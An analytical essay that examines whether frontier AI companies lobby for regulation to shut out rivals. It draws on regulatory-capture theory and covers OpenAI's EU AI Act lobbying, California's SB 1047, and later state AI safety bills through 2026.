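# Do AI labs lobby for regulation that shuts out rivals? The record from 2022 to 2026

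## The claim that labs want regulation as a barrier to rivals, and the competing explanations

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have told governments that they want regulation. The best-known request came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write if he were king for a day, and Altman proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit compliance. Critics argue that leading companies ask for such rules to protect themselves from challengers who cannot afford the licences and audits.

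The suspicion was present at the hearing from the start. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman had just raised the same danger, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He suggested setting the threshold by the computing power that goes into a model or, better, by what the model can do. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use, would mostly fall below it. He said he did not yet know who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

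### Where the idea comes from

The argument is much older than AI. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He asked why American oil refiners had wanted import quotas when a cash subsidy looks simpler. He reasoned that a subsidy would attract new refiners to share the cash, while a control on entry or output keeps the gain with existing firms. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US regulator that had approved no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

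The term "regulatory capture" is associated with Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it. It means that a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own benefit at the public's expense, which can make the rules stricter or looser. "Regulatory moat" is a narrower term for a rule that protects established firms because newcomers or smaller rivals cannot bear its costs. The moat hypothesis is the claim that AI labs support regulation to obtain such a rule.

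Why would a firm invite costs on itself? Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it pays. Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If a rule makes each extra unit dearer for the small firms to produce, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm pays for the rule too, but at an unchanged output it comes out ahead whenever

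Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in price and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost. The gain is largest when customers have nowhere else to go, and it disappears if they would all leave at the slightest increase. Costs can also rise far enough that some small firms quit and others never start. A mandatory product standard, Salop and Scheffman note, may shut rivals out "while being virtually costless to the predator".

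A hypothetical law that costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests, paperwork and auditors would take 0.1% of revenue from a firm with $10 billion in revenue. It would take 50% from a firm with $20 million, which would probably close. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm would pay nothing and would be, if anything, slightly better off than the giant. A mid-sized rival with $600 million would still pay about 1.7% of revenue, a burden it could survive. Whether the law works as a barrier to rivals therefore depends on its coverage threshold, the size, cost or computing power above which it applies.

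It also depends on what the threshold measures. Altman spoke of computing power and capabilities, so a well-funded newcomer with no revenue would have needed the licence he proposed. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote an economist they interviewed, who thought that the entry-barrier argument "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", and $10 million is 1% of a billion. That is a good reply on compliance costs but a weaker one on licences, because an agency can refuse or delay a licence however rich the applicant is.

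Regulation can shut out rivals without anyone intending it to. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), gives the example of US drug approval, whose costs large firms can bear far more easily than small innovators can. Another example is the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to exit. The fact that a law favours incumbents is therefore poor evidence that they asked for it for that reason.

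### The case for the moat hypothesis

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known version of the case in the summer of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which drew support from Baptists who sincerely believed alcohol was ruining America and bootleggers who would get rich selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, people who fear catastrophe make the moral case for regulation and big companies profit from it. The Decoder quotes him as writing that those companies should not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture" based on "incorrect claims of AI risk". His firm has since repeated the argument, saying that safety advocacy often helps "entrench the incumbents already in power".

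This version of the claim is strong because it holds even if some supporters of regulation are sincere. The bootleggers need people who are honestly alarmed. This also makes the claim hard to refute, since neither sincerity nor insincerity would count against it. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's own interests, and they list Andreessen's among their examples. His firm funds start-ups and so gains from lighter rules, which is a reason to check his claim but does not make it false.

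In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and wrote that companies should be open about what they are building.

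Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman took the company's side. Agreement with the White House on other matters has no bearing on whether a given bill burdens start-ups. But Sacks also needs stronger evidence than an alarming essay, namely a state bill that Anthropic backed and that would cost start-ups money.

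### Three explanations that need no moat

Labs may lobby, as most firms do, to reduce the duties that fall on them. This explanation, burden avoidance, is probably the right default for any industry. On this account, companies call for regulation in public out of politeness and begin lobbying in earnest once there is a draft text. Carrigan and Coglianese argue against Stigler that companies keep opposing costly rules and often lose. Wei and colleagues write that many AI firms that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private", and OpenAI had sent EU officials a white paper on their draft AI law before Altman asked Congress for licensing. Altman's public tone later changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Burden avoidance explains this change more simply, though someone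 who wanted regulation to shut out rivals might also have dropped the idea because the political mood had turned. It explains Altman's position in 2023 less well, because a company that wants few duties takes an odd risk when its chief executive agrees, as Altman did with Senator Lindsey Graham, that an agency should be able to put it out of business.

Rule shaping means backing mild rules, close to what a lab already does, to forestall stricter or conflicting ones. The classic text is an 1892 letter from the corporate lawyer Richard Olney to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied "the popular clamor" for oversight, while the oversight was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would protect the railroads from "hasty and crude legislation". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter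 and Moss, 2014) warns against relying too heavily on the letter, because it shows what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission then did.

The 2023 hearing shows some signs of rule shaping. Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for GPT-4, then its newest model. Marcus said that no company would want to train 190 versions of an expensive model, one for every country's rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which saves them new spending and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". This comes close to the moat hypothesis, because a rule that copies the leader's practices costs the leader much less to follow than it costs everyone else. The two explanations differ in how a company would respond if a legislator offered to exempt everyone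 else: a company that only wants a comfortable rule can accept the exemption, but one that wants a moat has to oppose it.

The labs say their support for regulation is sincere and that they back rules they believe reduce danger, even when those rules hurt them. Marcus, who had no reason to flatter Altman, sat beside him and told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". Altman also testified that he held no equity in OpenAI. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that some companies could genuinely put public health and safety first. Another expected that more self-interested actors might co-opt such positions, as in Andreessen's account. Demeanour is weak evidence, and a chief executive's private fears do not determine what his lobbyists do with a bill. A lab's support for a rule that hurts it would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

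### Predictions that can tell them apart

All four explanations predict that a lab will say it favours regulation, so that statement alone can't help us choose between them. Companies that favour regulation may also want different policies. At the same 2023 hearing, Altman proposed licensing, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress for rules on risky uses of AI and "not regulating the technology itself". Labs' positions on particular provisions are more useful evidence, including their positions on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

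| Provision | Moat hypothesis | Burden avoidance | Rule shaping | Sincere support | Shared prediction (no test between those that share it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Support, if newcomers need a licence too | Oppose | Support, if current practice is enough to qualify | Support, even if the lab itself might fail | Support for a licence the lab would easily get: all but burden avoidance |
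| Exemptions for small firms | Oppose, or push the threshold down | Indifferent, unless a higher threshold would free the lab too | Accept, to help the bill pass | Support, where small firms pose little danger | Acceptance of an exemption: all but the moat hypothesis |
| Liability | Oppose, since lawsuits go after the richest firm | Oppose | Seek a shield for firms that meet the standard | Accept | Resistance to open-ended liability: all but sincere support |
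| Audits | Support, if mandatory for rivals too | Oppose, or keep them voluntary | Support, against the lab's own standards | Support, with independent auditors and penalties | Support for some kind of audit: all but burden avoidance |
| Preemption | Oppose, if it sweeps away costly state rules and puts nothing in their place | Support, above all with no federal rule | Support, with a mild federal rule | Oppose, unless the federal rule protects as well | Support for preemption joined to a federal standard: all four |

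Altman's testimony doesn't clearly favour one explanation. The licence and audits he proposed fit three of them. His wish to leave room for small firms counts against the moat hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly, because OpenAI would lose little by sparing companies that pose no threat. OpenAI should worry more about a rival close to crossing the licensing threshold, and his proposal would have required that rival to get a licence.

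Exemptions in a finished law are even weaker evidence. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got a quota of 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. Legislators like small businesses and may exempt them regardless of what big companies want. The relevant evidence is a lab's own lobbying on the clause, and labs have had actual clauses to lobby on since California's SB 1047 in 2024.

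### Capture that weakens the rules

Andreessen and Sacks use "capture" in Stigler's sense, for incumbents who want more regulation. Scholars now use the word more widely. Moss and Carpenter call industry pressure to shrink regulation "corrosive capture" and think it is probably much more common today than pressure to expand it. In this wider sense, burden avoidance is also capture when it succeeds at the public's expense, so a lab that removes the core of a safety bill may have captured policy without wanting to shut out rivals.

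Either sort is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss, who think people diagnose capture far too readily, say that anyone who alleges it should do three things: define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to cause a good part of it. Nobody in the 2023 or 2025 exchanges came near that standard.

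In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States, and coded the transcripts. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that this was happening. One was the economist who discussed billion-dollar training runs. The other said that developers were not yet trying to build moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that will no longer apply once they do. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was captured at that point. Wei and colleagues identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

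These are informed opinions from a small sample, recruited partly through people the researchers knew. The researchers contacted nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI (models usable for many tasks), and they held the interviews before most of the American bills on which the labs had to take sides. Still, the interviewees, whose job was to watch the industry, mostly feared the opposite of what Andreessen feared.

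For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from the literature and media reports. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", followed by what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

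That looks like companies resisting rules, which favours the burden-avoidance explanation. But the count measures what journalists chose to write about during four busy moments, and it includes arguments that regulation stifles innovation whether or not they are right about the rule in question. A case in the count also doesn't show that any policy changed. The count could include a chief executive's complaint to a reporter about red tape, but it would miss a private meeting that got a clause removed unless someone told the press.

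## OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

Outsiders can request documents about private meetings from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and TIME magazine did so in 2023. Perrigo (2023) used the documents to report, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that OpenAI had tried to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

### Why the "high risk" label mattered

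The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on how AI was used. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and placed few or no duties on most others. It classed a third group as high-risk, including hiring, grading students, judging creditworthiness and policing. According to an estimate in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), 10 to 15% of AI systems would fall into this group. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight.

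General-purpose AI fits badly into this scheme, because a customer can use the same model to write a poem or to screen job applicants. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, that large language models "don't have an inherent use case". The Commission's draft left such models out. In 2022, France proposed including them while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. If general-purpose models counted as high-risk by default, OpenAI would have to meet the high-risk requirements for GPT-3 whatever its customers did with it. Classifying only the application would instead place those duties on the company that built the hiring tool.

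### The meetings and the white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees were worried that the Act would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared overregulation, but that its staff had not said what rules they wanted. OpenAI set out its preferred rules in September 2022, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials.

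At another meeting, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee told officials that "learning by operating", which means releasing models and adjusting them as people use them, was "of great importance". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted seven meetings between OpenAI and members of the European Parliament in 2023, four of them in March (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility" and assured her it was doing all it could on safety.

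### Four requests and Parliament's text

Perrigo compared the white paper with the text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. He called this the "final text" of the law, but it was Parliament's negotiating position, as his article acknowledged elsewhere. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records 499 votes for it and 28 against. Parliament then negotiated the text with the Council and the Commission.

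OpenAI's main request concerned default high-risk status. Under the French proposal, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed it qualified for this exemption, but objected that a company that looked for misuse could lose it, while one that ignored the possibility would not. It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI's point about incentives was sensible, and its proposed conditions closely matched what it said it was already doing.

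Parliament's text created a separate category, "foundation models", for powerful models trained on broad data, rather than treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported this. Article 28b, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their training data for bias, document the model and register it. They also had to use methods such as testing with independent experts. Developers of open-source models had to comply too.

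In April 2022, a draft report in Parliament proposed an amendment giving high-risk status to systems whose text would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI also recommended scrapping this amendment, which it feared would cover GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E. It proposed relying instead on Article 52, which required companies to disclose AI-generated content. Parliament's June 2023 text omitted the amendment and applied Article 52 to generative models, much as OpenAI had wanted. But it added duties that the white paper had not requested, including safeguards against illegal output and a public summary of copyrighted training data.

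OpenAI had less visible success on safety updates. The Act required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, and offered to withdraw a change and have it assessed if it caused harm. Perrigo reports no matching change in Parliament's text, which still imposed the provider's obligations on a company whose substantial modification of a general-purpose system made it high-risk. The request probably mattered less by then. OpenAI had noted in the white paper that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might not need the assessments.

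OpenAI's last request was for exemptions in education and employment. It agreed that a system that decides whom to hire should count as high-risk, but argued that one that helps a person draft a job description or exam questions should not. In the list of high-risk uses, Parliament replaced "advertising vacancies" with "placing targeted job advertisements", which covers drafting less clearly. It kept the clause on assessing students almost word for word, and added one on software that detects cheating in tests. Parliament's larger change was to count a listed use as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider that claimed this exemption had to notify the authorities, who had three months to object, and risked a fine if it had misclassified its system. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that the exemption "very much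 meets the wishes of OpenAI".

### Whether the white paper caused the changes

After reading the white paper for TIME, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." That is about right for two of the four requests and partly right for education and employment, but it does not show that OpenAI's lobbying caused the outcome. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while Parliament wrote the June 2023 text. Before OpenAI sent the paper, others had already raised similar objections. Google publicly opposed high-risk duties for general-purpose models in April 2022. Members of Parliament had filed thousands of amendments by June 2022, and Schyns quotes one from a right-wing group that would have kept general-purpose systems out of the Act unless something else brought them in. The US government also sent European governments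 a paper with similar objections in the same month as OpenAI.

The case that the industry as a whole had an effect is stronger. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed high-risk status for systems like ChatGPT. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year, and Parliament later moved to the milder approach. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the lobbying worked. That's plausible, but conservative members also opposed the proposal, and it had the practical problem Toner described. Nobody has shown what Parliament would have done without the meetings.

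OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Leufer summarised the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate" and complained that OpenAI boasts of its safety work but refuses to have it made a legal minimum. His criticism is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did offer to make misuse assessments and countermeasures a legal condition of its exemption. But its draft clause included no outside check on the quality of the assessments.

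The dates also complicate the charge that OpenAI said one thing in public and another in private. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's Senate testimony. By then he wanted licences for the most capable models, which is consistent with thinking GPT-3 harmless. A remark he made in London in May 2023, the month of the testimony, is more awkward for him. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

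### Moving the duties to smaller firms

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use. In a July 2022 paper quoted by Schyns, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft and its co-signers argued in an industry letter that the Act did not need a special section on general-purpose systems.

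Companies that deploy models are often much smaller than those that build them, so this could raise rivals' costs without any licence or ban. Suppose that examining a model's training data costs €1 million. If the developer does it once and splits the cost equally among 100 customers, each pays €10,000. If every customer has to do it, each pays €1 million, which a bank can afford but a ten-person start-up can't. The start-up may also be unable to examine the data at all, because the developer holds it.

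But most of these companies are customers of the model developers, and a developer gains little by making its own product expensive to use. The argument is stronger where the developer also sells applications. Microsoft, for example, was building ChatGPT into its Office programs, where it competes with start-ups that license models from others. In the market for models, moving the duties downstream makes it easier for rivals to enter, since new developers escape the duties too.

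Lobby groups disagreed about whether regulating general-purpose AI would hurt small firms. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some of its members to sign a letter against such regulation. The letter came from BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft founded. The alliance advised its members not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms. BSA replied that the rules would also hurt small developers, who would face "sometimes technically insurmountable requirements to enter the market". The alliance was thinking of firms that build on existing models, while BSA was thinking of firms that train their own. Parliament tried to protect firms that build on models by requiring foundation model developers to give them documentation and technical access, and by voiding unfair contract terms imposed on small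 companies.

The later negotiations fit the moat hypothesis less well. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft wrote to member states that the rules should focus "only on the most capable category of models". An estimate cited by Corporate Europe Observatory put about ten providers in the top tier then under discussion, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. A company seeking a barrier would not ask to regulate itself and exempt its smaller rivals. Microsoft may only have been making the best of a tier it expected anyway, but Google asked negotiators to reject the tier altogether. Microsoft had also asked them to remove references to independent experts. Burden avoidance predicts all of this. OpenAI's white paper fits it too, though the conditions OpenAI offered also show some rule shaping.

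### The start-ups lobbied on the same side

Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, are the kind of company that a regulatory moat is supposed to keep out. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding and had eighteen employees that autumn. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, wrote that the rules on foundation models would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, O was key to turning the French government against the rules.

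The evidence about Aleph Alpha is more circumstantial. Germany, which hoped to build its own AI industry, moved towards the French position in the autumn. French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, and afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". The three governments then opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

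The start-ups may well have been right that the rules would hurt them most. If so, the rules could have protected large companies from competition, but those companies were also trying to weaken the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory suspects a closer alliance between the two groups, noting that Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had invested in Mistral. Even without such an alliance, the start-ups had enough reason to resist the rules.

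### The 2024 law and the Code of Practice

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final talks as a 36-hour marathon. The law as adopted dropped the term "foundation model" and regulated "general-purpose AI models" in a separate chapter, with duties that took effect in August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, so most small developers avoid these costlier duties. Neither article requires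 developers to use independent experts, a requirement Microsoft had wanted removed from the text.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* treats the reliance on a voluntary code as a victory for the industry. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports the group's finding that the companies then pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The US government also objected to the draft.

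OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the finished code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is weak evidence of sincere support, because the underlying duties bind every developer whether or not it signs. It fits rule shaping well, since the companies had helped to shape a code they could accept. The signatures of the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha suggest that they could accept it too.

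### Reopening the Act

Before the duties on its models took effect, OpenAI asked for lighter European rules. In the company's 2025 *EU Economic Blueprint*, policy chief Chris Lehane called on the EU to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. The company wanted to keep rules that helped AI grow and revise those that did not. heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* reports that OpenAI also wanted much more investment.

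By November 2025 the Commission was considering delaying fines under the Act's transparency rules until August 2027, according to Fortune (2025). The delay would be part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had complained that the Act defined "high-risk" AI too broadly. In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the revision largely to lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

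A delay in fines helps a start-up at least as much as it helps Google. OpenAI now publishes the training summaries that the law requires, and in 2026 it promised to keep strengthening its compliance. A company that has already paid for compliance could gain from strict enforcement against competitors that have not. But in Europe the labs have so far publicly asked for simpler rules and narrower definitions instead.

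## Company positions on state bills, from SB 1047 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that resembled what Altman had asked Congress for a year earlier. It would have required safety assessments and outside audits for the most expensive AI models, but not a licence. Most of the large companies that took a position on it wanted it stopped or changed.

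### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Its computing threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the duties in its analysis of a later bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

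An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

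On 21 August OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE", which said it supported federal regulation. Google registered its position with the legislature as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered "concerns". A Meta executive complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

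Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building very large models, supported SB 1047. Anthropic first registered "support if amended". After the legislature changed the text, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

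### Why the opposition counts against a moat

Critics such as a16z said that SB 1047 would crush small companies. If so, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have protected them from smaller rivals. But if the $100 million threshold spared nearly every start-up, the bill would have done little to shut out rivals, and the opposition shows only that the companies didn't want the duties, as burden avoidance predicts.

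OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules gives the moat hypothesis little support. SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* points out, so a rival could not have escaped it by moving to Texas. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His criticism is fair, since OpenAI's chief executive had asked for mandatory tests and audits fifteen months earlier.

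Musk's support also fits the hypothesis poorly. xAI was a latecomer trying to catch up with OpenAI, and regulation that shuts out rivals should hurt latecomers. But Musk had warned about AI for years and was feuding with OpenAI, so his position is weak evidence about anyone else's motives.

### The open-weight objection

The critics' better argument was about liability rather than compliance costs. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies argued that the bill would make a developer liable for harm from models that other people built from its model. Meta publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download and adapt. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

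Meta might therefore have stopped publishing its models. Start-ups that adapt those models and can't afford to train their own would then have had to rent models from a closed lab or give up. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes this as the opponents' ultimate fear. It quotes Fei-Fei Li, co-director of a Stanford AI institute that takes some funding from Google and IBM, as saying the bill "might protect the Big Tech". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) said they shared the aim of responsible AI development, but they also feared harm to the open-source community. No coverage threshold would have prevented the start-ups from losing their supplier, because this would have happened even if the law didn't cover them.

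The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models still under the developer's control. That answers the concern about the shutdown duty but not the one about liability, so I think the objection still holds as a claim about what the bill might have done.

There is much less evidence that the labs wanted this result. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and stood to gain if Meta withdrew, yet neither supported SB 1047. The exception is Anthropic, which also sells closed models and came closer to supporting the bill than any large lab except Musk's.

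### What Anthropic changed

In July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would not support the bill as it stood. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to choose what went into their protocols, but to publish them and tell the truth about them. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share the liability even if a terrorist had misused the model.

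The letter also asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, narrow whistleblower protections, remove the checks on cloud customers and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Anthropic got about half of what it asked for. The legislature eliminated the Division and substantially narrowed pre-harm enforcement, as Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in August. But the amended bill gave another state agency some of the Division's powers, including the power to set binding requirements for auditors, and still let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. The rules on cloud customers, whistleblowers and reporting deadlines were largely unchanged.

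These amendments weakened the bill. The state could originally have sought large penalties from a company with a careless safety protocol even if it had caused no harm. Under the amended text, the state would mostly have had to wait for harm or persuade a court to issue an order. Anthropic had a respectable reason for wanting the changes. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first use of it had uncovered many ambiguities, so a state agency might well have prescribed the wrong things. But liability is a poor deterrent for the worst cases. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, so the other $45 billion in damage gives it no extra reason to be careful.

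Several of Anthropic's requests seem inconsistent with an attempt to shut out rivals. It wanted an agency to be able to raise the coverage threshold so that the law would cover fewer models over time. It also proposed that an adapted model should count as a new one only if the adaptation cost $10 million or 10% of the original training cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $400 million to train, the threshold would be $40 million, far more than an ordinary start-up spends. Another request fits such an attempt better. Anthropic asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, a kind of rule that can protect small customers from getting worse terms than large ones. Anthropic said, correctly, that the section was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

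The company's acceptance of liability is the best sign in the letter that its support is sincere, since we would expect a company with other motives to resist liability or ask for protection from it. Its requests on enforcement look more like attempts to avoid regulatory burdens.

### The bills that followed

The later bills had lighter requirements for developers than SB 1047, at least until 2026. Of the trade groups in the table, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents companies including Amazon, Google and Meta, and a16z backs the American Innovators Network.

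| Bill | Main content | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic for; OpenAI critical; Meta mildly favourable once it had passed; California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet "oppose unless amended"; Chamber of Progress against | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | Anthropic's Jack Clark critical of the 2025 text; CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance against | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 |
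| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability shield for AI developers | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks with annual outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for; CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and American Innovators Network against | Signed 6 July 2026 |
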